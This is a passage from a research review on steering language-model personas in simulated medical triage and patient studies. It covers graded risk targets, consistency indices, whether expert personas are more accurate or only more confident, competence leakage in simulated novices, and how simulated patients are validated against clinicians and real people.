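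It is less clear which end of each attribute is harder, because the papers don't give numbers split by both attribute and end. The low end is harder when all six attributes are pooled, but for some of them "low" means behaving badly. For example, the prompt for low fairness tells the model to favour friends and people of high status, which models may resist because of their training. Low risk aversion doesn't involve behaving badly in this way, and bending a protocol does so only weakly. The few remarks by Hu and colleagues suggest that the high end may be harder for risk aversion, since their voting scheme failed to help there. For high protocol focus, three of their setups got a perfect score, but a model guessing between two answers would get three scenarios right one time in eight.

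Qwen's net six switches on risk aversion may be just enough for significance by McNemar's exact test. Protocol focus had only three scenarios, which is too few for any model to reach significance. If a setting switched the answer correctly in 25% of scenarios and wrongly in 5%, a study would need nearly 60 scenarios for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

### Targets with more than two levels

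Most persona specifications have a middle level, but a test that compares only high and low leaves it out. Several newer studies, including one on the fear of missing an illness, use graded targets.

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, gave models 1,248 versions of emergency vignettes. They told each model how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to send someone to the emergency department unnecessarily, using seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. If a missed emergency is $k$ times as bad, the model should refer any patient whose chance of an emergency is above

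$$\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

A patient should be referred to the emergency department if their chance of needing emergency care is above 9% when a miss is ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, above 50% when the two errors are equally bad, and above 91% when an unnecessary referral is ten times as bad as a miss. A patient with a 30% chance should therefore be referred only in the first case.

In separate queries, Yamin and colleagues asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care. They compared these probabilities with the model's decisions to work out which ratio it had effectively applied. GPT-5.4 followed the requested ratios closely even with minimal reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always adjusted in the right direction but not as far as asked, particularly at the extremes. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly adjusted when reasoning was off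 or at its minimum, but followed the ratios well with more reasoning.

So a capable model can act out many degrees of caution when it is given a number. Given only a label such as "low risk tolerance", a model might treat "low" and "medium" as nearly the same ratio. Researchers could check this for TriageSim's personas by using the same method to recover a ratio for each level. They could also tell whether a level had changed the nurse's threshold or her estimate of how ill the patient was, provided she gave her estimates under the same persona.

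The result may not hold for every kind of decision. An earlier paper, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), used four diagnosis tasks in which the model could also put off deciding, at a stated cost. GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout all struggled to adopt the costs they were given.

Graded personas can work very well outside medicine. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, wrote eight personas for Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from risk-averse to risk-seeking, and had it forage at one of nine locations. Locations further out offered larger rewards but a higher risk of predator attack. The risk preference inferred from the model's choices rose steadily with the intended level across the eight personas. The averse, neutral and risky personas foraged at average locations of 3.1, 4.5 and 7.2. The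 average without a persona was 4.3, so the neutral persona barely changed it.

The same model made a net two switches out of eight on risk aversion in triage. It can evidently act on a risk setting, so the weak triage result probably comes from the scenarios and their prompts, or from medical norms that don't apply to foraging. But the foraging personas also stated an intention to seek or avoid risk, which makes them easy to follow.

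In *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage*, Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues (2025) labelled each answer to military triage scenarios from 0 to 100 for attributes such as ingroup bias. In one scenario, treating a soldier from one's own unit scores 100 for ingroup bias, and treating an enemy scores 10. The language model only estimates these scores, and a formula picks the answer nearest the target. Alignment with the targets was 31% better on average than without steering. The study covered four attributes, but neither risk aversion nor protocol focus was among them.

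Grading the target does not by itself produce graded behaviour. With answers at 10 and 100, every target above 55 selects the soldier, so targets of 60 and 100 give identical decisions. Distinguishing them requires scenarios with answers at other points on the scale. The researchers also compare the target with the average score of the chosen answers. That average can't distinguish a moderate nurse from an erratic one, because alternating between 10 and 100 matches a target of 55 exactly.

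The same approach did less well on non-medical questions in *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Models steered by prompt again had trouble with the low target. Scoring the answers and picking the one nearest the target reduced that problem, but accuracy was still only about 55% to 68%.

Personality research also uses graded settings. *SAC* (2025) gives each trait five intensity levels with matching adjectives, but it measures the model's answers to questions about traits, which may not predict its behaviour. *Persona Dosing* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activity instead of its prompt. For sycophancy in one model, targets of 20, 40, 60 and 80 produced averages of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. Across seven traits and three models, however, only 14 to 22 of the 28 requested settings could be reached.

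### Kohane's index of change and consistency

A steered model may also become more or less consistent from run to run, which accuracy doesn't measure. Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proposed an index that combines accuracy and consistency. Three models chose which of two patients should get a doctor's only free appointment the next day. Each model judged 200 pairs three times, and its choices were compared with Kohane's own. The models then repeated the task after seeing 100 of Kohane's decisions on other pairs.

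The Alignment Compliance Index is

$$\text{ACI} = (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}) + \lambda\,(P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}),$$

where $C$ is the model's agreement with the clinician and $P$ is the agreement between its own runs. Both are Cohen's kappas, and Kohane set $\lambda$ to 1, which gives them equal weight.

| Model and steering | Agreement with clinician | Agreement between runs | ACI |
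|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, shown 100 decisions | 0.17 → 0.26 | −0.14 → 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown 100 decisions | 0.17 → 0.05 | 0.09 → −0.16 | −0.37 |
| GPT-4o, told to maximise healthy years of life | 0.17 → 0.09 | −0.14 → 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown decisions that put eye pain first | 0.31 → 0.31 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.00 |

The highest value in the study, 1.07, came from a model that agreed less with the clinician after steering but became perfectly consistent, which outweighed the loss. The comparison is also a little unfair, because Kohane hadn't made the reference choices by counting years of life. A value of zero is ambiguous too. Claude scored zero when it ignored the new priority for eye pain, and again on an easier version of the task where it had agreed with the clinician perfectly from the start.

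Consistency across runs and agreement with the labelled answers are more useful when considered separately. If a "strict" nurse gives the same answer in every run, the persona has made her predictable, but only agreement with the labelled answers shows whether it has made her strict.

### What a labelled choice leaves out

The field hospital scenario offers two possible plans for the six casualties. A real medic could also send for help, or first triage the six to find out which were dying. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that their system assumes a fixed set of choices, handles one attribute at a time, and has no link to clinical outcomes. This kind of test can't show whether a cautious nurse asks more questions, or how a model behaves when given both high risk aversion and low protocol focus.

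The military setting also limits the results, because most of the scenarios are about who should get scarce care, whereas a triage nurse in a civilian hospital mostly judges how urgent one patient is. Later work in the same DARPA programme moved further from that judgement. The attributes in McVay, de Visser and colleagues, *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, no longer include risk aversion or protocol focus. They are the patient's blame for the situation, loyalty to one's own unit, personal safety, and whether to search for more casualties or stay with current ones. Participants' written answers in the programme predicted how they behaved in a virtual-reality triage exercise, which gives some support for using written choices to measure people, but nobody has shown the same for a steered model.

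A bigger problem is that the wording may reveal the answer. The prompt defines the attribute, and Ravichandran and colleagues wrote the answers to display it, so a model can succeed by matching one text to the other. Their results suggest that this matching is enough. They also tested two versions of Kaleido, a model that judges whether an action supports or opposes a given value but does not play a medic or make triage decisions. Both versions scored 100% on protocol focus and 87.5% on risk aversion, as good as or better than every steered model.

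A simple control would be to ask each model which answer a risk-averse medic would choose, without asking it to act as one. If it does equally well on that question, its score on the original test may show only that it can recognise the risk-averse answer. If it recognises that answer but doesn't choose it when steered, rewriting the definition of risk aversion is unlikely to help.

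## Whether an expert persona is more accurate or only more confident

Researchers can't label one answer to a dilemma "expert" the way they can label one risk-averse, because novices and experts are both trying to give the correct answer. Experience should show in how often a clinician is right and how well she can tell when she might be wrong. TriageSim's expert nurses stated more confidence than its novices, but the published results don't show whether they were right more often. Research outside medicine gives reason to doubt that they were, because personas seem to change a model's confidence more easily than its accuracy.

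### Confidence in experts and laypeople

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The high school and college questions came from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The hardest came from GPQA, a set of questions written by people who have or are pursuing doctorates.

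The researchers had the model answer ten questions in one prompt and, in a separate prompt, estimate how many of the same ten it could get right without answering them. Separating the two tasks reduced overconfidence on hard questions. On GPQA chemistry, GPT-4o predicted a score of 69% when it answered and estimated in the same prompt, and 51% when it only estimated. Its actual score was 38–39% in both setups.

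The same method then served for three personas: an expert in the subject, a layman, and a randomly chosen person. In psychology, overplacement means overrating one's own performance compared with other people's. Xu and colleagues adapted the idea into a score for each persona:

$$(C_{\text{persona}} - A_{\text{persona}}) - (C_{\text{self}} - A_{\text{self}}),$$

where $C$ is the predicted share of correct answers, $A$ is the actual share, and "self" is the model without a persona. A positive score means that the model overrates the persona more than it overrates itself. (This reverses the usual sign, since a person who did the same would be underrating herself relative to others.)

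Suppose a model without a persona predicts that it will answer 7 of 10 questions correctly and gets 6 right, an overestimate of 1. As an expert it predicts 9 and gets 6, an overestimate of 3, so the expert's score is 3 − 1 = 2 questions. As a layman it predicts 3 and gets 6, an underestimate of 3, so the layman's score is −3 − 1 = −4. In all three models, the expert scored above zero and the layman below it, while accuracy stayed about the same. The randomly chosen person scored below zero in Llama and GPT-4o and near zero in Claude. The paper plots these scores without printing their values, so the size of the effect is less clear than its direction.

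The researchers also used different prompts for answers and for confidence, which affects what the result means. The answer prompts used "You are a" followed by the role. The confidence prompts described someone called A, who was an expert or a layman in the subject, and asked how many questions A could answer. No expert persona rated its own answers. The models were instead predicting how well experts and laypeople do, and a prediction of 3 out of 10 may be about right for a real layperson facing doctoral-level physics. If so, the confidence estimate was reasonable, but the layman persona answered more questions correctly than a real layperson would.

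A second experiment in the paper is closer to how TriageSim's nurses report confidence. Its prompts gave the models a race, gender and age group, and asked how many questions they could answer themselves. Accuracy again changed little, but Llama and Claude predicted lower scores as women than as men. GPT-4o showed almost no difference. A persona can therefore change how confident some models say they are, though an expert version of this prompt would better test the experience attribute.

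Models also report more confidence when they rate their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, presented answers to six open models as either the model's own earlier reply or the user's writing. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked. A nurse agent that rates its own triage decision may therefore be overconfident at any experience level, leaving an expert persona less room to raise its confidence further.

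### Whether expert personas answer better

*Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2025) is the largest comparison of personas. It tested seven models with 162 personas, ranging from "nurse" to "Fidel Castro", with 30 versions of "helpful assistant" as controls, and with no persona. The controls show how much accuracy changes when only the wording changes. Accuracy stayed close to the no-persona result with the controls and varied more with the other personas.

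On MMLU, expert personas did better on questions in their own field than expert personas from other fields did (p = 0.009). Their advantage over using no persona was less reliable. The table ranks all 193 conditions by accuracy, with 1 as the best.

| Subject | No persona | Matching experts (average) | Best matching expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Computer science | 22 | 22.7 | 5 |
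| Psychology | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Health | 1 | 58.6 | 4 |

The health row is the least encouraging for anyone building a simulated clinic. The average is a little unfair because the eleven healthcare personas include a veterinarian and an orthodontist, but even the best of them ranked below using no persona at all. Ranks can also exaggerate small differences. In GPT-4, the average accuracy across the tests differed by only 4.6 points between the best and worst of all the personas.

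*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks. Expert personas either helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. But irrelevant details also affected accuracy. In Llama 3.1 70B, the worst of six favourite colours made a significant difference in 59% of tasks. Choosing the worst of six inflates that figure, but a small gain from the word "expert" still means little unless it is larger than the effect of a favourite colour.

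Expert personas can also make answers less accurate. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) report in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, Mistral 7B correctly worked out the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got it wrong when given a mathematics expert persona. The researchers suggest that a persona makes the model focus on following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. If so, describing a veteran nurse in detail could make an agent sound more confident while making its answers slightly less accurate.

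These mixed results resemble those of Abdullahi and colleagues, whose emergency roles raised accuracy on stroke patients and often lowered it on routine ones. Among medical experiments, *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* comes closest to testing increasing seniority. In it, GPT-4 and Mixtral judged where in the brain a seizure had started. As the role rose from medical assistant to neurologist to epilepsy expert, confidence increased along with performance, by 9% in GPT-4 and 8% in Mixtral.

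The researchers calculated this confidence from how the models divided the likelihood among seven brain regions, on a scale from 0 for an even spread to 1 for a single region. That scale doesn't give the chance of being right, so comparing the 9% with GPT-4's gain in performance can't show whether the expert was overconfident. The study reports calibration for different prompting methods, but only performance and confidence for the roles.

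The ladder also changes more than seniority, because a medical assistant isn't a junior neurologist. A better ladder would give the same cases to student, resident and consultant personas in one specialty. No published experiment seems to have done this while recording both stated confidence and accuracy.

### Why a simulated novice may know too much

The clearest evidence comes from simulated schoolchildren, because researchers can compare them with real ones. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" Is Not Enough* (2026) tested six models by prompting them to answer reading questions as fifth-graders, who are about ten years old. Real pupils got 68.7% right, while the models got between 95.6% and 98.5%, with GPT-5.4 at 97.4%. By the study's measure of distance between score distributions, random guessing, which scored 37.8%, was closer to the real pupils than any of the models were.

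*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls this problem the competence paradox. A model playing a novice still has expert knowledge that a real novice never learned, and this knowledge shapes its reasoning even when the prompt tells it to act otherwise. According to *HACHIMI-II* (2026), training makes the problem worse because it rewards models for being correct and helpful.

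*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) uses the term competence leakage for knowledge or reasoning that doesn't fit the persona's assigned profile. A correct answer can still count as leakage. For example, an agent playing a nurse in her first week would be unrealistic if it heard about tearing chest pain, asked for the blood pressure in both arms and suspected a torn aorta, even though this is excellent nursing.

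Lower accuracy wouldn't prove that the simulation worked, either. *HACHIMI-II* describes models that play weak students and either solve the problem anyway or make a mistake at a step where the student wouldn't. A nurse agent could fail in the same way if it spotted the torn aorta but called a pulse of 112 normal, though a real novice could check the pulse against a chart. *StudentSim* (2026) cites earlier work in which simulated students differed from real ones in both the share of problems they solved and the type of errors they made.

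Models can lower their accuracy a little on request. In the experiment by Luz de Araujo and Roth, average accuracy on MMLU rose with the persona's level of education, from "uneducated" to graduate level. Luz de Araujo and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.7 percentage points per level. Over the five steps from lowest to highest, that is about 3.5 points, whereas the simulated fifth-graders needed to lose nearly 30.

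The effect also depends on the model. The performance of the largest Llama and Gemma models followed the persona's education level in 51% to 88% of tasks, but the smaller ones and all the Qwen models mostly showed no significant trend. The researchers also explicitly instructed the models to match their performance to the persona's level of knowledge, but this brought no consistent improvement. This matters for clinical simulations because a clearer instruction is the obvious remedy, and it does work for attributes such as caution.

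Helpfulness training can't be the whole explanation, because *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that models without instruction training also struggle to "unknow" things. They reproduce many typical human errors, but usually less often than people make them.

One possible solution is to have the model predict, in the third person, what a novice will do next, instead of asking it to be the novice. *HACHIMI-II* does this for particular students. The difference between predicting and role-playing may also explain the odd result for laymen in the confidence experiment. The models predicted a low score for a layman but did about as well as usual when they answered as one. A designer could likewise ask the model what a nurse in her first month would do next, instead of telling it that it is that nurse. This is only a promising guess for triage,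 since the method comes from simulations of students.

Other researchers change the model itself. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) explores removing knowledge from a model, and *StudentSim* trains each simulator on one real learner's records. A hospital version of *StudentSim* would need records of what individual novice nurses asked, missed and decided.

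### What a confident agent does next

Confidence seems to affect what models do, so an expert persona that changes a model's confidence could do harm beyond misleading people who trust the recorded number. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual questions and measured their confidence. They then repeated the questions with an option to decline.

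GPT-4o declined 57% of the time. Each increase of 0.1 in its earlier confidence, measured by adjusted answer probabilities, lowered its chance of declining by about 12 percentage points. In all four models, stated confidence also helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after the researchers accounted for answer probability. However, stated confidence was less useful than answer probability for predicting whether an answer was correct.

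To test cause and effect, the researchers strengthened or weakened a pattern of internal activity associated with confidence in Gemma 3 27B. The model declined 66.5% of questions at the lowest confidence setting and 7.0% at the highest. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. For every 100 questions asked, this works out to 50 correct answers instead of 20, and 43 wrong answers instead of 14.

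The result is a little less surprising than it looks, because the pattern may include a general willingness to answer as well as confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found it by comparing questions the model strongly preferred to answer rather than decline with questions where that preference was weak. They also changed the model's internal activity directly, and nobody knows whether the word "expert" in a prompt does anything similar.

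Where a model answering questions would decline, a nurse agent can ask another question, take another measurement or call a senior colleague. An expert persona may make the agent do these things less often, either by raising its underlying confidence or by leaving that unchanged and lowering the confidence it needs before it decides. Models can adjust this requirement when told to. When Kumaran and colleagues gave models explicit confidence thresholds, the models declined more often as the threshold rose, although Gemma needed a reworded prompt before it responded much.

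Stopping early could lower accuracy. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) gave Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 increasing amounts of the relevant information about each patient, and diagnostic accuracy rose roughly in a straight line. If triage works the same way, the last useful question adds about as much accuracy as the first. An expert who skipped it out of confidence would then be less accurate than if she had asked it, even if she knew only as much as the novice.

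In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), set in a real primary care clinic, the model's confidence rose during conversations but was not associated with diagnostic accuracy. So if TriageSim's experts became more confident than its other personas late in a conversation, that would be weak evidence that they had asked better questions.

TriageSim's simulated nurses log their confidence at every turn, so a researcher could directly test whether the logged value affects their behaviour by pausing a conversation, changing only a logged 0.9 to 0.6 and seeing whether the agent asks another question. If it does, even a persona that only makes an agent sound more certain could change how it triages patients. If it doesn't, the agent might still be acting on an underlying confidence that the logged number reflects poorly.

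### Measuring confidence and accuracy together

A test of the experience setting should use the same cases at every experience level and report stated confidence, accuracy and calibration for each level. The invented results below show what readers would miss if the test reported only confidence.

| Experience level | Average stated confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
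| Novice | 60% | 70% | −10 |
| Intermediate | 75% | 71% | +4 |
| Expert | 90% | 72% | +18 |

The expert is barely more accurate than the novice and is much too confident. This persona setting still gets a perfect result on TriageSim's measure, because confidence rises at every step. The last column is useful alongside the expected calibration error, which would treat a nurse who is 10 points underconfident the same as one who is 10 points overconfident.

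An expert persona can improve a model's average calibration without improving its judgement. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model without a clinician persona got 93.5% of its diagnoses right, with an average confidence of 78.4%. An expert persona that added 10 points to every confidence rating would bring the two averages closer together. But the model was already too confident on some cases with conflicting evidence, and adding 10 points would worsen its calibration on those cases. Researchers should therefore report results for difficult cases separately.

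They should also check whether confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. In that study, a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 88% of the time. Adding 10 points to every rating would not change this figure, but an expert who judges her own limits better should raise it.

A study needs enough cases to detect a change in accuracy, which is much harder to detect than a change in confidence. Suppose an expert persona raises stated confidence by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points between cases. About 20 cases would be enough to detect the rise 80% of the time. Now suppose the persona also raises accuracy by 3.5 points, as much as the whole range of education levels did, and that on 10% of cases only one of the novice and expert personas is right. Detecting that gain 80% of the time would take about 640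 cases. A study with 50 cases would almost certainly detect the extra confidence and miss the extra accuracy, and its author might wrongly conclude that the expert persona was only more confident.

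## Checks on simulated patients: clinician ratings, repeated runs and reworded prompts

Researchers have checked patient personas in ways they have rarely tried on clinician personas. Besides counting features of speech, as TriageSim did with patients' disfluency, they have asked clinicians whether a persona is recognisable, repeated and reworded prompts, and compared simulated answers with those of real people. All these checks would also work on a nurse agent's risk tolerance or guideline adherence.

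### Asking clinicians whether the persona comes across

*PatientSim* (Kyung, Chung and colleagues, 2025) builds simulated emergency patients from hospital records, with personas that vary in personality, language proficiency, memory for medical history and confusion. Six personalities, three language levels and two memory levels make 36 personas. The 37th is a highly confused patient, who always has a neutral personality, intermediate language proficiency and good memory, because confusion tends to hide the other traits. When the researchers made ordinary patients confused and changed nothing else, an automated rater's scores for personality, language and memory each fell by about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. Strict adherence to guidelines might likewise hide a nurse agent's high tolerance for risk.

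Four clinicians each talked to 27 of these patients, usually for 10 to 15 minutes, and then rated how realistic each one was and how well it matched its persona. The average rating was 3.89 out of 4. The patients all ran on Llama 3.3 70B, which had done best in automated ratings of eight models. Those earlier ratings show that this kind of check can catch a persona that fails. Qwen2.5 72B scored 4.00 as an overanxious patient but only 1.71 as a distrustful one. Kyung and colleagues suggest that safety training may make it harder for models to play hostile characters.

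*GPAgentBench-2K* reports that two senior physicians reviewed 32 conversations and judged, yes or no, whether the patient's behaviour reflected its persona. They said yes for 87.5%, or about 28 conversations, and agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.81). But half of the conversations had a standard persona, which a simulator could probably pass while ignoring personas altogether. The other 16 had challenging patients, who had poor memories or were confused, and if every standard conversation passed, only about 12 of these did.

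In both studies, the clinicians could see the persona description, so they knew what to look for. *TherapyGym* (2026) used a harder test, in which an annotator correctly matched all 40 conversations to 10 candidate patient profiles. However, a single fact about a patient's life can identify a profile, and a nurse's attitude to risk provides no such clue.

### Why recognising a persona isn't enough

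As with the bold and cautious physicians in *The Persona Paradox*, a nurse agent's persona can show in its words without reliably changing its decisions. For example, two nurse agents might see the same man with stomach pain and both assign him acuity level 3, though one tells him it's better to be safe than sorry and the other says these things usually settle down. A clinician reading the transcripts would match both nurses to their personas, even though risk tolerance had changed only their wording. Showing an effect on the decision requires comparing the same patient's acuity level across risk-tolerance settings, which a single transcript doesn't allow.

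Kyung and colleagues separately measured what the personas changed. After each conversation, the clinicians listed up to three possible diagnoses. GPT-4o mini, playing the doctor with the same patients, listed five. The persona ratings in the table are the automated ones.

| Patient's personality | Persona rating (out of 4) | Model's list included the right diagnosis | Clinicians' list did |
|---|---|---|---|
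| Overanxious | 3.88 | 94% | 88% |
| Neutral | 4.00 | 71% | 83% |
| Distrustful | 4.00 | 65% | 71% |
| Impatient | 4.00 | 59% | 76% |
| Verbose | 3.71 | 59% | 71% |
| Overly positive | 3.94 | 38% | 69% |

The persona ratings are nearly the same for every personality, so nobody could have used them to predict that the model's success would range from 94% to 38%. Overly positive patients probably caused this gap by playing down their symptoms. With about 17 patients per personality, a gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but the clinicians' 19-point gap could easily be. Each patient had a different medical record, so the illnesses may explain part of either gap.

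*DischargeBench* also has both kinds of evidence. Two emergency physicians talked to 48 simulated patients and rated whether the personality came across. They disagreed that it did in only 8% of ratings. Personality also affected how well the patients answered questions about their discharge plans. With GPT-5.5 as the teacher, neutral patients scored 0.80 and distrustful ones 0.53. But the patients kept their personalities during the questions, so a distrustful patient may have learned the plan and still answered badly.

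To apply this to risk tolerance, a researcher could run the same patients at low, medium and high tolerance, remove the final acuity levels from the transcripts, and ask clinicians to guess the setting. Random guesses would be right a third of the time, so 15 correct answers out of 30 would be significant. The researcher would then compare the acuity levels across the three settings. If clinicians can sort the transcripts but the acuity levels don't differ, the setting has changed only the nurse's style.

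Clinicians rating guideline adherence should see the triage protocol instead of the persona. They would mark each step as done or skipped, so a simulated nurse would get no credit for merely sounding strict.

### The same persona in two wordings

In the study of simulated care-seeking, Harada had Gemini 2.5 Flash play ordinary people who felt ill and choose one of ten actions, from waiting to calling an ambulance. Harada presented each persona both as a paragraph and as a list, so "Budget is tight" became "budget=tight" in the list.

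Both wordings led to the same action in all 40 pairs of persona and illness, but the model had answered both in the same batch. Its first answer was in its context when it wrote the second, so it may have repeated that answer. Harada then ran the wordings separately on 24 pairs, three times. The two wordings led to different actions in none of the pairs in the first run, 2 in the second (8.3%) and 11 in the third (45.8%), so a single run is not enough to judge the effect of wording.

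Harada's comparison of mild and red-flag cases offers weak evidence that prompts are least reliable where mistakes are most dangerous. The wordings gave different results on 2 of 24 mild cases (8.3%) and 10 of 24 red-flag cases (41.7%). But each figure comes from a single comparison, and the rate had varied by more than the gap between them on one fixed set of moderate cases. When Harada repeated the red-flag and moderate cases eight to ten times each, the wordings gave different results about 80% of the time in both groups. That rerun did not include the mild cases.

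The 80% also overstates the effect of wording. Even at temperature 0, where a model should nearly always repeat its answer, each wording produced its most common action in only 53% to 57% of runs, so two runs of the same wording would agree at most 57% of the time on average and disagree at least 43% of the time. Rewording therefore added at most about 40 points, and perhaps far fewer. It isn't clear why identical prompts gave such different answers at temperature 0, and this should be investigated before anyone relies on the 80%.

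Changing the wording can also push decisions in one direction. With a stronger version of the list, average urgency fell from 3.54 to 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 9, and the number of simulated people who chose to visit a clinic fell from 5 to 1 out of 24. In a nurse agent, a shift like that would look just like a higher tolerance for risk.

A test of risk tolerance therefore needs several wordings of each level. The over-triage rates below are invented.

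| Wording of the persona | Low risk tolerance | High risk tolerance | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adjective | 41% | 35% | 6 |
| A full sentence | 33% | 38% | −5 |
| A list of attributes | 37% | 32% | 5 |

A study that used only the adjective would report that the setting works, while one that used only the sentence would report that it has the opposite effect. The average difference is 2 points, much smaller than the differences between wordings. Researchers should also run each version several times on the same patients, in separate conversations, so that they don't mistake ordinary variation for an effect of wording. For guideline adherence, some wordings should not mention vital signs, in case the nurse checks more of them only when told to.

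### A persona can be stable and still wrong

A simulated nurse who starts a shift cautious might become less so as it goes on. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, tested for such drift using personas based on five published cases. Each simulated patient talked to a neutral listener for nine exchanges and filled in a standard questionnaire, scored from 0 to 6, after the third, sixth and ninth. In four of the five models, severity rose during the conversation, but only by 0.08 to 0.22 points. Across 50 separate runs, scores typically varied by only 2–4%, and nearly a third of the questionnaire items got the same answer every time.

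The steady scores were mostly too high. The real patients scored between 2.64 and 5.25, while each model's average across the same five cases fell between 4.92 and 5.48. The models scored the mildest case, a woman with a real score of 2.64, between 4.08 and 5.37. Their scores for dietary restriction varied from case to case, but they gave every patient a nearly maximum score for body dissatisfaction.

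Models told to play a healthy person scored close to zero, so they could portray both ends of the scale but not the middle, a gap Haase and colleagues call the "missing middle". More detailed personas hardly helped. The amount of detail explained 1% of the variation in scores, while the choice of model explained 49%. A nurse agent with "medium" risk tolerance could similarly make almost the same decisions as one with "low" or "high" tolerance.

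Drift is probably a small problem in TriageSim's short conversations, but it could matter in a simulated shift. To measure it, a researcher could have one nurse agent triage 20 patients in a row, with similar borderline patients near the start and the end. If an agent with low risk tolerance puts the early ones at level 2 and the later ones at level 3, it has become less cautious. For guideline adherence, the researcher would count the protocol steps the agent skips for each patient. The researcher should also change the order of patients between runs, so that the effect of a difficult patient late in the shift isn't mistaken for drift.

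### Comparing personas with 99 people

In *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared personas with members of the public. Each of 99 participants read three of four hospital discharge summaries and answered ten questions about each. Eight questions were factual, such as whether the reader knew the diagnosis, and two asked how clear or difficult the summary seemed. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered the same questions as personas that differed in education, gender and how often they saw a doctor.

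The researchers compared the personas' most common answer with that of the matching people and counted how many options apart the two were. They also split each human group in half at random, 200 times, and measured the distance between the halves. This shows how much two samples of the same kind of people would differ anyway.

| Questions and group | One half of the people against the other | Models against people |
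|---|---|---|
| Factual, less education | 0.44 | 0.66–0.91 |
| Factual, more education | 0.36 | 0.59–0.88 |
| Impressions, less education | 0.38 | 1.13–1.63 |
| Impressions, more education | 0.65 | 0.75–1.25 |

On factual questions, the models' typical answer was less than one option away from the human one, though a second sample of people always came closer. The models did worse on questions about impressions, and their answers also varied less than people's. For one long and difficult summary, people chose a less favourable option (C or D) in 23% of their answers about impressions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 never did, even when told to reason first. That comparison is a little unfair because it set a single persona against a mixed group of people, but the models' answers about impressions also covered too narrow a range in the main experiment, which used varied personas.

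The models also chose "I don't know" and "Not provided" too rarely. On several factual questions, more than half of the participants answered that the summary didn't give the information, while Sonnet 4.5 almost always answered as if it did. The model may have picked up details that ordinary readers missed, in which case its answers were too well informed for its persona, as those of simulated novices often are.

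One of the errors exaggerated the effect of the personas by creating a difference between education groups that hardly existed among the real participants. When prompted to answer as a person with less education, Sonnet 4.5 rated the summaries as fairly unclear. The real participants with less education most often chose the most favourable rating for three of the four summaries, and the two education groups had the same most common answer on 33 of 40 questions. A large gap between a simulated cautious nurse and a simulated bold one could likewise come from a stereotype.

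### When everyone with the same persona is alike

The loss of variation is clearest in psychiatry. Two people can have the same total on a depression questionnaire with different symptoms. One may sleep badly and have no energy, while the other feels worthless and can't concentrate. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared 17 models with real respondents who had the same totals. The real people differed from one another 1.5 to 11 times as much as the simulated patients did. At higher depression totals, the models reported all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts in at least 99% of responses, compared with only about half of real respondents.

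Clinicians who rate one patient at a time can miss that simulated patients are too alike, because each may be plausible on its own. In *TalkDep* (2025), two psychologists gave 12 simulated patients with depression an average of 3.92 out of 5. *The Average Patient* gave the same personas to seven models, and the answers typically had only 41% of the variation found among real people. *MentalHospital* (2026) asked three clinicians to score how distinct its simulated patients were as well as how realistic, which comes closer to testing for this lack of variation.

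Simulated people can differ only through their persona descriptions or through randomness in the model's answers. Three levels each of experience, risk tolerance and guideline adherence make 27 personas. If the model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt, a simulated hospital with a thousand nurses based on these personas has at most 27 kinds of nurse.

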